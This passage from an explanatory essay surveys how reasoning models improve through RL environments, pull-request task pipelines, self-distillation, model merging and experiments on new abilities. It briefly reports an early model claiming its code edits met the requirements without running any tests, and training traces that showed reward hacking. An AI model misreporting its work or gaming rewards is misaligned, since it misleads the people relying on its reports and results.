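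Some of the improvement depends on longer reasoning, because the length limit grew 16-fold during training. Microsoft AI gained little by raising the output limit further at test time, from 128,000 tokens to 256,000. The AIME 2025 score rose from 95.0% to 97.0%, and scores on four science and programming tests rose by less than a point or not at all. Testing the final model at 8,000 tokens would be more informative, because it would show how much of the skill remains when the model has to answer briefly.

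The reasoning traces also changed. One AIME problem requires the sum of three values of a constant. A weaker version of the model guessed candidates using numbers in the question and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates, checked each against the conditions of the problem, rejected one and gave the correct answer, 240. Microsoft AI selected these examples, and they can't establish that the weaker model never checked its candidates. They do show the model behaving differently without having imitated another model's traces of that behaviour.

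### Practising tasks that take many steps

An attempt at a mathematics problem is a single response, whereas an attempt in agentic training is a series of actions, and the model has to react to the result of each one. Microsoft AI's software tasks are an example of agentic training.

1. A server starts a fresh container, an isolated working copy of a computer system. It holds a code repository as it was at a certain date. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature.
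2. The model writes some reasoning and calls one of two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and edits files.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model sees. All earlier steps remain in view.
4. The model continues until it replies without calling a tool, or until it reaches a limit on steps, length or time.
5. A grader runs tests that the model has not seen and sets the reward.
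6. Training compares that reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. Every token that the model wrote, at every step, gets the same advantage.

When one reward is spread evenly over a long attempt, a success also rewards any wasted steps, but comparing many attempts corrects much of this. Suppose a quarter of the attempts at a task succeed, so that each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the model reads an irrelevant file equally often in successful and failed attempts, the effects cancel: 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0.

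Now suppose the model makes 120 attempts and runs the project's tests in half of them. It succeeds in 24 of the 60 attempts with testing and in 6 of the 60 without. The overall success rate is again 25%. The average advantage is (24 × 1.73 − 36 × 0.58)/60 ≈ +0.35 for attempts with testing, and about −0.35 for attempts without. Training therefore makes testing more common, although nobody set the grader to reward it. The method needs many attempts to pick out useful steps, so it uses a lot of compute. In Microsoft AI's largest RL run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model.

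Microsoft AI saw a change of this kind. In an early excerpt, the model listed its edits and wrote that they met the requirements without running any unit tests. Later in training, it regularly ran them. It also began to search a repository for evidence before changing anything, whereas weaker versions had spent many steps on the mechanics of editing. The trillions of tokens of code used to train the base model surely covered unit tests, so RL can't have introduced the idea. The model seems to have learned when to use it, which is a large part of being good at this work.

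### Turning pull requests into practice tasks

An environment for software tasks needs working code, a clear problem and a reliable grader. Microsoft AI makes most of its environments from pull requests, changes that programmers proposed to public projects on GitHub. A suitable pull request supplies a real problem and the tests its author wrote to check the solution.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share kept from the previous stage | What the stage removes |
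|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 102 million | – | – |
| Basic filter | 4.87 million | 5% | Changes that were not merged, touched 15 or more files, lacked new code or tests, or had no linked issue report |
| Automatic build | 2.08 million | 43% | Projects that an AI agent could not install and run |
| Test signal | 745,452 | 36% | Changes with no test that failed before the fix and passed after it |
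| Verification | 265,617 | 36% | Tasks that gave wrong or inconsistent results in the training system |

At the build stage, an agent reads the repository and writes instructions for installing everything the project needs. The pipeline then runs the project's tests twice, first with the author's new tests but without the fix, then with both. Tests that go from failing to passing are used to check whether a model has solved the problem, and tests that pass both times are used to check whether it has broken something else.

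Verification repeats the check on the servers used for RL. The tests must fail on the unchanged code and pass with the author's fix in several trials. Many tasks fail verification because the training servers restrict memory, time or internet access, or because the tests give different results from one run to the next. Training on such a task would sometimes penalize a correct solution.

About one pull request in 380 survives filtering, leaving 265,617 from 94,044 repositories. Another agent then reviews the problem descriptions and rewrites the poor ones, because some issue reports contain little more than "fix things" while the tests check for something specific. Microsoft AI also deletes the later history of each repository so that the model cannot look up the fix. For many rejected projects that run properly, it has models write new problems and tests.

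The filters favour small, well-tested changes with a clear purpose, so a model trained on these tasks gets little practice at deciding what to build or at working in a project without tests. The tasks are also largely human data, because people wrote the code, reported the problems and wrote the tests, while the model produces only the attempts. Each container is destroyed after use, so nothing carries over from one task to the next except through training. Silver and Sutton describe a more ambitious approach, in which an agent learns from a continuous stream of experience over months or years.

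Other developers use similar pipelines on a smaller scale. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 Python tasks. They also report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. That is less than a tenth of Microsoft AI's verified collection, yet the two models' scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by only 0.4 points. The models differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think the number of coding environments alone determines the score.

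### Environments that models write

Developers increasingly have models write whole environments for practicing work that pull requests don't cover, such as booking travel, managing stock or preparing a financial report. Microsoft AI starts from a plain description of a service. A model then writes the tools, fills a database and invents user requests, and the pipeline runs the intended solution to check that it works. This produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. Microsoft AI does not report how much they added to the final scores.

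*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale and measured the gain. The team at Alibaba generated 64,900 environments for office work, software, data analysis and other fields. Each includes a simulated user who can change the task while the agent is working, for example by replacing the table the agent has based its analysis on.

One model builds the workspace and the user. Another separately writes the grader, which combines fixed checks with a model's judgement. A third runs the assembled environment and tests the grader on a correct solution and several deliberate failures. It reports any faults to the model responsible, and this repeats until the environment passes or reaches a revision limit.

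Zou and colleagues trained three Qwen models in the resulting environments. Average scores on six agentic benchmarks rose by 8.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 27-billion and 4.1 for the 35-billion. Scores improved in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The training combined supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts, reinforcement learning and, for some models, on-policy distillation. The environments were clearly useful, but we can't tell from these averages how much of the gain came from practice and how much from imitation.

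Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, give a better-controlled result for RL. They started with 100 command-line tasks and had a model rewrite each one to suit the agent being trained. They first measured the agent's success rate on the original task. The system could then make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at about the same difficulty, and could do each by changing the task in depth or by broadening it. It scored the options with

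score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

where p is the predicted success rate after the change. The score is highest when the agent should succeed half the time. Suppose it solves the original task in 20% of its attempts. The system assumes that simplifying the task in depth will add 25 percentage points, giving p = 0.45 and a score of 0.97. Varying the task leaves p at 0.2, with a score of 0.32, and making it harder gives a score of 0.04. The system therefore chooses to simplify. These predicted shifts are fixed assumptions rather than measurements. A rewritten task entered training only if its model-written solution passed its own tests.

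Wu and colleagues compared this with three standard ways of prompting a model to create new tasks. With few-shot prompting, the model imitates examples. With Self-Instruct, it creates related tasks, and with Evol-Instruct, it makes tasks more complex or broader. Each method supplied 100 working environments, and the team trained Qwen 3.5 35B on them with GRPO. Both tests in the table are versions of Terminal-Bench.

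| Training environments | tb-core, pass@1 (%) | tb-2.0, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| Few-shot | 43.2 | 24.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 |

On each test, the best standard method achieved most of the gain that Envs-FORGE did. Evol-Instruct added 6.8 points on tb-core, compared with 9.2 for Envs-FORGE, and Self-Instruct added 4.3 on tb-2.0, compared with 6.4. Few-shot environments added only 3.2 and 1.1 points, so the way the environments were made mattered a good deal. Envs-FORGE's lead of 2.4 points on tb-core and 2.1 on tb-2.0 (about two of the 89 tasks) could easily be noise, although it appeared on both tests. Envs-FORGE also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 77.1%, and it added 6.8 to 9.2 points on tb-core for models from 4 to 35 billion parameters. The main comparison doesn't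 include a model trained on the 100 original tasks, so it isn't evidence that rewriting them was worthwhile.

These results fit poorly with a strong version of the practice view because the number of environments was so small. A hundred tasks can hardly teach command-line work from scratch. It seems more likely that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned to apply it reliably, as with the 817 examples in *LIMO*.

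### What environments cost

If practice is the source of new skills, the supply of good environments could limit progress. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. Most prices they heard for a single task were between $200 and $2,000, with rare cases near $20,000 for complex software work. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale.

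Environments that simulate a product cost more, but developers can reuse one for hundreds of tasks. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to Barber and Denain, who cite SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Kourabi and Patel's report. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000.

The computation used on a task may cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times over its lifetime. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories to pay for better ones. Redwood Research estimated the cost for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Five uses in Mechanize's estimate make 320 attempts,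 which is within Redwood's range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the price of an attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. A laboratory that runs its own chips may pay much less than $15 per million tokens.

Spending on environments is growing quickly but is still small compared with spending on computation. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain compare that sum with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The two companies differ in size, and the $19 billion covers much more than RL, but the gap is wide enough that money for environments is unlikely to be the main constraint.

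The interviewees were more worried about quality. One founder said finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer laboratory said it is hard to find people to oversee the work and to make sure contractors aren't just using language models. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, a lower threshold than Microsoft AI's. One suggested including some tasks the model can't yet solve, since they may become learnable with more training, and dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

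Automation makes some environments much cheaper. Microsoft AI's pipeline produces about 20 environments a minute with a usable test signal, using a model capacity of 12 million tokens a minute. Each environment therefore takes 600,000 tokens, or $9 at Mechanize's price, excluding servers and staff. But the pipeline depends on the public record of tested code, and few other kinds of work have a similar record. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in environments for office tasks such as filing expenses or updating customer records, where someone has to build both the software and the grader. One laboratory researcher warned that many of the website copies on offer are too buggy to be useful.

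## The view that the three sources feed one another

Microsoft AI used models to build many of the environments in which MAI-Thinking-1 practised, and it fine-tuned the model on records of its own attempts. The company kept model-written text out of pretraining but relied on it in post-training. A fifth view of the gains is that recipes like this one are normal, and that better data, longer reasoning and practice are steps in one cycle. In this view, a model uses a lot of computation to find good answers, a check selects them, training lets the model produce them with less computation, and the improved model can search further.

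If the three sources feed one another, it makes little sense to ask which one produced a gain, because the same reasoning trace can be the result of long inference, a rewarded attempt in RL and a training example for the next model. But the view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that developers can keep a gain and build on it, and the second is that each gain makes the next one larger or easier to achieve.

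### A model as a source of training data

In a January 2025 comment that Willison (2025) quoted, Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". If o1 eventually stumbled on the right answer after working on a problem for a long time, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from the transcript and train o3 on the rest, so that o3 would reach the answer much sooner. Gwern expected most of the computation to go into this kind of search inside the laboratory, while users would get smaller, cheaper models distilled from the result.

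This was an outsider's attempt to work out what people at OpenAI believed. Gwern cautioned that until such training improves skills far from the tasks a model practises, it may raise benchmark scores once and then leave progress at its earlier pace. Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from in work without an automatic check, such as summarising a book. In such work, a model that searches for longer could end up with a worse answer than its first guess.

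A month later, Ord described a similar cycle, called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means giving a model, M₀, far more computation, for example by letting it reason at length. Distillation means training a new model, M₁, to produce the amplified model's answers without the hidden reasoning. Developers then amplify M₁ and repeat the process.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training moved the network's suggestions towards the search results. After 40 days of training, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone played at about the level of a human professional, and search during the game added more than 2,000 points. Ord thought it unclear whether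 the method would work for language models, since its gains might level off quickly or each round of this training might need a larger network.

The idea has a longer history in machine learning. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed a method of this kind called expert iteration, and DeepMind extended its own similar method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. Zelikman and colleagues applied the cycle to language models in 2022 with STaR. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question. They fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers, then used the improved model for the next round.

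Ord describes training a model on the answer alone, but STaR and many later methods train it on the full reasoning. With these methods, each attempt can stay as long as before, and the model saves compute by needing fewer attempts.

### One hard problem through a full turn of the cycle

The example below follows a mathematics problem through the cycle under Microsoft AI's sampling rules. The success rates and the 20,000 tokens per attempt are invented.

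1. The model solves the problem in 12% of its attempts. It starts with 16, and there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case it makes a full group of 128. About 15 of those are right, so each right answer costs about 170,000 tokens.
2. The grader picks out the right answers, and there are just enough of them for the group to be used in training.
3. RL makes the successful reasoning more probable. After many rounds on this problem and others like it, the model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and a right answer costs about 33,000 tokens.
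4. The developer fine-tunes a newer base model on the saved traces. The new model starts near 60% without repeating the search.
5. The developer returns to a harder problem that the old model solved in only 2% of its attempts, too rarely to train on. If practice on the easier problems has raised the rate to 12%, the harder problem can now go through the same cycle.

The cycle continues only if training on the first problem also helps with the harder one. If the harder problem had stayed at 2%, the model would have become much more efficient at problems it could already solve, but the cycle would have stopped. Gwern's caveat is about the same kind of transfer between whole fields of work.

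### Self-distillation in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI has published a detailed description of such a loop in a large model. In its version of self-distillation, the company collects attempts a model made during RL and uses them for SFT on a mid-trained model that has had no RL. It then continues RL from the fine-tuned model.

In early runs, small numerical differences between the systems that generated attempts and those that trained on them sometimes built up until the run collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the parameters were damaged many steps before the scores fell. Fine-tuning a fresh model on the saved text kept the skills without the damaged parameters. It also let the company leave out traces that showed reward hacking.

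Microsoft AI used the same procedure to carry progress to newer base models. When a better pretrained or mid-trained model became available, the company fine-tuned it on traces from the existing run and continued RL from there. This suggests that much of what a model gains from RL can be stored as text and transferred to another model. It is good evidence that developers can keep their gains, but weaker evidence that the gains compound, because the company doesn't separate the effects of better base models and further RL. The company's log-linear curves also suggest diminishing returns.

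The company compared several ways of choosing the traces and summarised the results without giving scores.

Training on about a million traces was enough to match the model that wrote them. At the company's usual batch size, a thousand steps of RL use at least seven million attempts, and the runs lasted thousands of steps. So reproducing the result of RL takes far fewer traces than the number of attempts RL needs to reach it. Using many more traces added little and risked narrowing the model's output, which would leave less room for exploration when RL resumed.

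Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, found the same thing in controlled experiments on much smaller models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RL for 1,000 steps and saved every attempt. They then fine-tuned the original base model on only the last batch, which is 0.1% of the attempts. On a set of logic puzzles, this reduced the average gap to the RL-trained model from 71.9 points to 0.9. One batch was not enough for a 360-million-parameter model on school word problems, where it left a gap of 5.2 points, but training on the last 50 batches reduced the gap to 0.9. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in RL goes into discovering better answers rather than learning from them.

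**Right and wrong answers.** Microsoft AI found that a set of traces that included wrong answers worked about as well as one with only right answers. It used only right ones in the end because it had plenty. Sheng and colleagues also trained on every attempt, right or wrong, and their analysis explains why this can work. Let π be the model that wrote the traces and q the model that learns from them. SFT on everything π writes minimises

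loss = KL(π ‖ q) + constant,

where KL measures how far q's probabilities are from π's. The loss is lowest when q equals π. If RL has raised the success rate from 10% to 60%, a model that copies all the resulting attempts should also end up near 60%. It needs no grader, because the reward has already shaped the model it is copying.

By the same logic, a student that copies attempts from early in the run should end up like the early model. Sheng and colleagues tested this by presenting the batches in reverse order. The student's score on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it trained on earlier and earlier attempts.

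Repeating the original RL updates on the saved attempts worked much worse. The score first rose, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. RL updates push a model towards successful attempts and away from failed ones. These effects balance when the model is learning from its own text, but once the student differs slightly from the model that wrote the attempts, the updates can widen that difference.

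Filtering can still help. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student averaged 50.0% after training on all of a smaller teacher's traces, 53.5% with only the traces that had correct answers, and 50.3% with only those that had wrong answers. But a seven-billion-parameter student rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on wrong-answer traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's traces with wrong answers could teach better than correct solutions written by people.

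A trace with a wrong answer can still contain a sensible plan and mostly sound steps. Models trained on these traces therefore seem to learn largely a way of working through problems, as with the partly wrong solutions in *s1*.

Traces from very early in the run left the new model noticeably weaker, and it needed many more RL steps to recover. Models improved more in later RL when the traces came from several strong checkpoints than when they came only from the last one. Microsoft AI suggests that such a mixture is more varied and leaves the model more to explore. Sheng and colleagues got good results from the last batch alone, but they measured the score immediately after fine-tuning and did not resume RL. Traces that preserve a model's score may therefore not preserve all of its capacity to improve.

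For the same number of tokens, Microsoft AI also got better results from a wider variety of problems than from more traces per problem. Choosing traces at random worked better than choosing the shortest ones. This result is some evidence against Gwern's idea of training on cleaned-up solutions, although picking short traces is not the same as cutting dead ends out of long ones.

The stage of training also matters when the student is a different model. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) fine-tuned students from several model families on attempts saved throughout a teacher's RL. This worked less well than fine-tuning them on new solutions from the finished teacher. They point out that even a correct early attempt may lack behaviour that the teacher learned later. They closed the gap, on average, by starting with problems the teacher always solved and then training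 the students to prefer right attempts over wrong ones. Reusing attempts could save a lot of computation. A study they cite found that generating attempts accounted for 87% of the energy used in post-training one of the Olmo 3 models.

### Combining specialists into one model

Developers often train specialist models in parallel because each field needs its own tasks and settings. They then have to combine the specialists' gains in one model, or the next round of training will start from a model that has only some of those gains.

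Microsoft AI used self-distillation for this as well, fine-tuning one model on traces from its three specialists. Mathematics, science and coding made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their traces are long. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples and only 2% of the tokens. The company found that it was important to balance the number of examples, and that the imbalance in tokens did no harm. In the final stage of RL, which was mainly about safety and style, the company had to include some science and coding problems to stop the model's reasoning from slowly getting worse.

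The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, argues against fine-tuning on the specialists' traces, because a model that has to work in every field would be especially exposed to its own uncorrected mistakes. Upstage used on-policy distillation instead and sent each prompt to the relevant one of its twelve specialists. It did not reward right answers, so the student needed only one attempt per prompt but lost a chance to surpass its teachers. Upstage accepted this because its goal was to match them.

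The third approach is to combine the parameters directly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a 375-billion-parameter model for which the institute trained five specialists with RL and merged them in a few minutes. For most parameters, it averaged the changes from only the specialists that had changed that parameter. If only one specialist changed a parameter, raising it by 0.004, the merged model kept the full increase, whereas averaging over all five would have reduced it to 0.0008. For the parameters that process every token, the institute used a more elaborate method that avoids counting shared changes twice.

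The table compares the model before RL, the relevant specialist and the merged model. BrowseComp tests web research, τ³-Banking tests customer service at a simulated bank, GDPval tests professional work, and IFBench tests the ability to follow precise instructions.

| Test | Before RL (%) | Specialist (%) | Merged model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
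| GDPval | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

Merging lost about a third of the specialist's gain on the banking test. But the merged model beat the specialist by 4 to 6 points on BrowseComp and IFBench, and it gained 8 points on Terminal-Bench, although none of the specialists had trained for that test. Skills from different fields seem to have reinforced one another on these three tests, which must happen for the cycle to compound. After merging, the institute fine-tuned the model on 330 billion tokens, using data generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the released model is not the product of this process alone.

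Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, merged two specialist models based on Olmo 3 7B, one for mathematics and one for code. For each layer, they calculated the parameters that best reproduced each specialist's output on text that specialist had written. The merged model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. On most tests it scored slightly below the better specialist, but it had no weak field. On AIME 2025, it scored 38.3%, compared with 43.3% for the mathematics specialist.

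Both of these mergers combined models that started from the same parameters. Training on traces doesn't require shared starting parameters, so it can also transfer skills to a new base model.

### Loops within a run, between models and through environments

A single RL run is already a loop, because each batch of attempts is used to update the model before it writes the next. Developers usually discard the attempts after one use, though they can contain useful behaviour alongside mistakes and detours. In *ROSS* (2026), a later checkpoint relearns selected parts of the model's earlier attempts.

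A loop between model generations takes longer, because a developer has to produce a new base model first. Microsoft AI's transfer of traces is one example. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI puts records of its agents' attempts into mid-training, that is another.

Models can also improve other models by making training tasks for them. For tasks that change the state of a system, such as updating a database, Upstage's pipeline carries out a change, records the effects and writes a test for them before writing the instruction that an agent will receive. A stronger model could presumably write harder tasks and better tests, which would let its successor practise on work that earlier environments did not cover. For each model to keep improving the next, though, the models trained on these tasks would also have to become better at making new ones.

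The Institute of Foundation Models used an advisor model to help a solver model find solutions worth training on. The advisor could see the reference solution and the hidden tests. It reviewed the solver's work and gave hints about where to look, but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The solver completed 54.1% of 168,990 tasks alone. When it retried the failed tasks with the advisor, the share solved at least once rose to 73.0%. On one set of command-line tasks, it rose from 30.5% to 66.9%. Some of the increase must come from having another try, and the institute does not report how many of the tasks the solver would have completed on a second attempt without hints. The hints drew on reference solutions, so the new training data contained guidance that the solver could not have supplied itself.

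## Can a trained model solve problems its base model cannot?

A cycle of search and training can keep going only if the model becomes able to solve some problems it previously couldn't. RL should make this happen often if practice teaches new skills, but rarely if post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

### What counts as a new ability

A higher pass@1 is weak evidence of a new ability, because the model may only have become more reliable. A stricter test is whether the trained model solves problems that its starting model fails even after a very large number of attempts. The problems must also be absent from the training data, since a model could otherwise recall the answers.

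A model can fail a problem many times by bad luck, so testing many problems of the same kind gives a firmer result. If a model fails all 128 attempts at one problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). If it fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 equally hard problems, that upper limit falls to about 0.02%.

Many gains from RL are on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after RL but had got wrong before it, when it always chose the most probable token. When the base model sampled its answers instead, it succeeded in 23.5% of attempts and solved every problem at least once in 64 tries. Short RL runs mostly improved how the model formatted its answers, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

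*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL enabled a model to solve some problems that its base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says the clearest case was a set of puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, which the base model did poorly on. It adds that such evidence usually comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why. Several teams have since built artificial tasks so that they know what a model has already seen.

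### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately.

1. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by reordering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.
2. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and collected its correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function does.
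3. They trained it with RL on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded only the correct final string.
4. They tested it on combinations of functions that it had learned in step 2 but never practised combining.

| Last stage of training | Two functions (%) | Three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15 | 2.6 at most |
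| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The model that practised on pairs of functions also solved about 15% of problems with four, so it had evidently learned something more general than how to handle pairs. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. A model that already knew the basic Countdown operations solved 35% of three-level problems after practising combinations only on strings.

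Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue and colleagues' pass@k comparison missed such learning because the base models already did well on most of the test problems at large k. Averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill that helps only on the hard ones. On Yuan and colleagues' hard string problems, where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero, RL raised pass@k substantially.

Combining functions may not have been new to the model, because Llama must have encountered many nested function calls in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives some support to this possibility. In its experiments with chained algebra problems, RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the SFT data had included chains of two, and some examples of chaining seemed essential. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reused 24 of Yuan and colleagues'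 functions, likewise describes SFT as supplying the parts that RL recombines.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by using RL to train models on pairs of problems joined into one. On test questions made from three problems, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after this training and 46.4% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Practice at combining skills clearly helps, but the comparison models already solved around half of these questions, so the results don't show a model solving problems it previously could not.

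### Sudden success after long failure

Sun and colleagues chose problems that their starting model could not solve. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and generated new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

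Ordinary GRPO made no progress on this family because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. A program that passes 12 of 20 tests earns 0.6 and one that passes 8 earns 0.4, so GRPO can reinforce the better of two failed programs. Training stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. But when the team switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

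The long plateau probably included more successes than it appears to. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate would give GRPO about four successes per step to reinforce.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that RL can't help on problems the base model never solves. The result depended on partial credit, which gave the model more information than whether it had succeeded. Partial credit failed on a harder family of problems, where the model never produced a complete solution. In one case, practice on easier puzzles worked as a substitute for partial credit. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but training on similarly difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

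In a second experiment, the team used RL to train the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised simulating gravity and containers that move separately, among other skills. On several new combinations of these skills, it scored 60% to 70%, up from almost zero. But it scored below 10% on the hardest versions of the tasks it had practised, and stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball will follow a perfectly repeating path.

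### Learning a shorter method

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step the model took. The task uses invented rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. If the rules allow *ae* to become *c* and *bc* to become *a*, a model can reduce *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. It can also learn to go directly from *bae* to *a*, a valid combined step that is not among the rules.

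The team pretrained a small model on random chains of single steps, then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to one letter. The model could write only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the hard problems one step at a time. The test had five difficulty levels with 16 problems each. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After RL, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During RL, it first became better at single steps, and combined steps became more common than single ones only after thousands of rounds.

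Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised scores faster than GRPO at first but soon levelled off. A model can reach the right letter through an invalid step, and fine-tuning on that attempt reinforces the step. GRPO also uses failed attempts, where invalid steps are more common than in successful ones, so training makes those steps rarer.

The model later developed combined steps only if its pretraining chains often contained several reductions in a row. When the team included a similar number of reductions but scattered them, these steps did not develop.

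Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. After SFT on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits with 16 attempts at each. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that it had never needed in training.

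The starting model might have solved many of the longer circuits with a higher token limit, since it was nearly perfect on those that fit. RL taught it a more compact method, which counts as a new ability only under a fixed limit on length. This is still valuable in practice, because the trained model does in a few steps what would otherwise take a long and expensive answer.

### Why experiments disagree

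Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to explain why some researchers find new abilities and others don't. (Yang Yue, who led the earlier comparison with base models, is a different researcher.) They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems and controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem required. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

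Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems the team used for RL. The pretrained model could occasionally solve longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations. RL on these raised pass@128 in that range and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. RL on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not produce such gains.

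They conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence. The model usually fails such problems but solves them in some of many attempts. Microsoft AI's rule of training on problems of middling difficulty targets a similar range.

Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data presented the same kind of problem in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These examples were all very simple, with only two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL could not teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

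This explanation reconciles much of the evidence. Yang Yue's team tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan's and Sun's teams used tasks with little or no coverage. It less easily explains why pass@256 fell during RL when Yang Yue's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, since the base model failed about 31% of the test problems in 256 attempts and so had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps too few of the training problems lay at the edge of the model's competence, but experiments with tiny models on artificial problems can't establish that.

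Mid-training also helped extend the models' range. With the same total computation, models that had mid-training on problems at the edge of their competence, followed by RL, scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than models trained with RL alone.

### Chess and the flat pass@16

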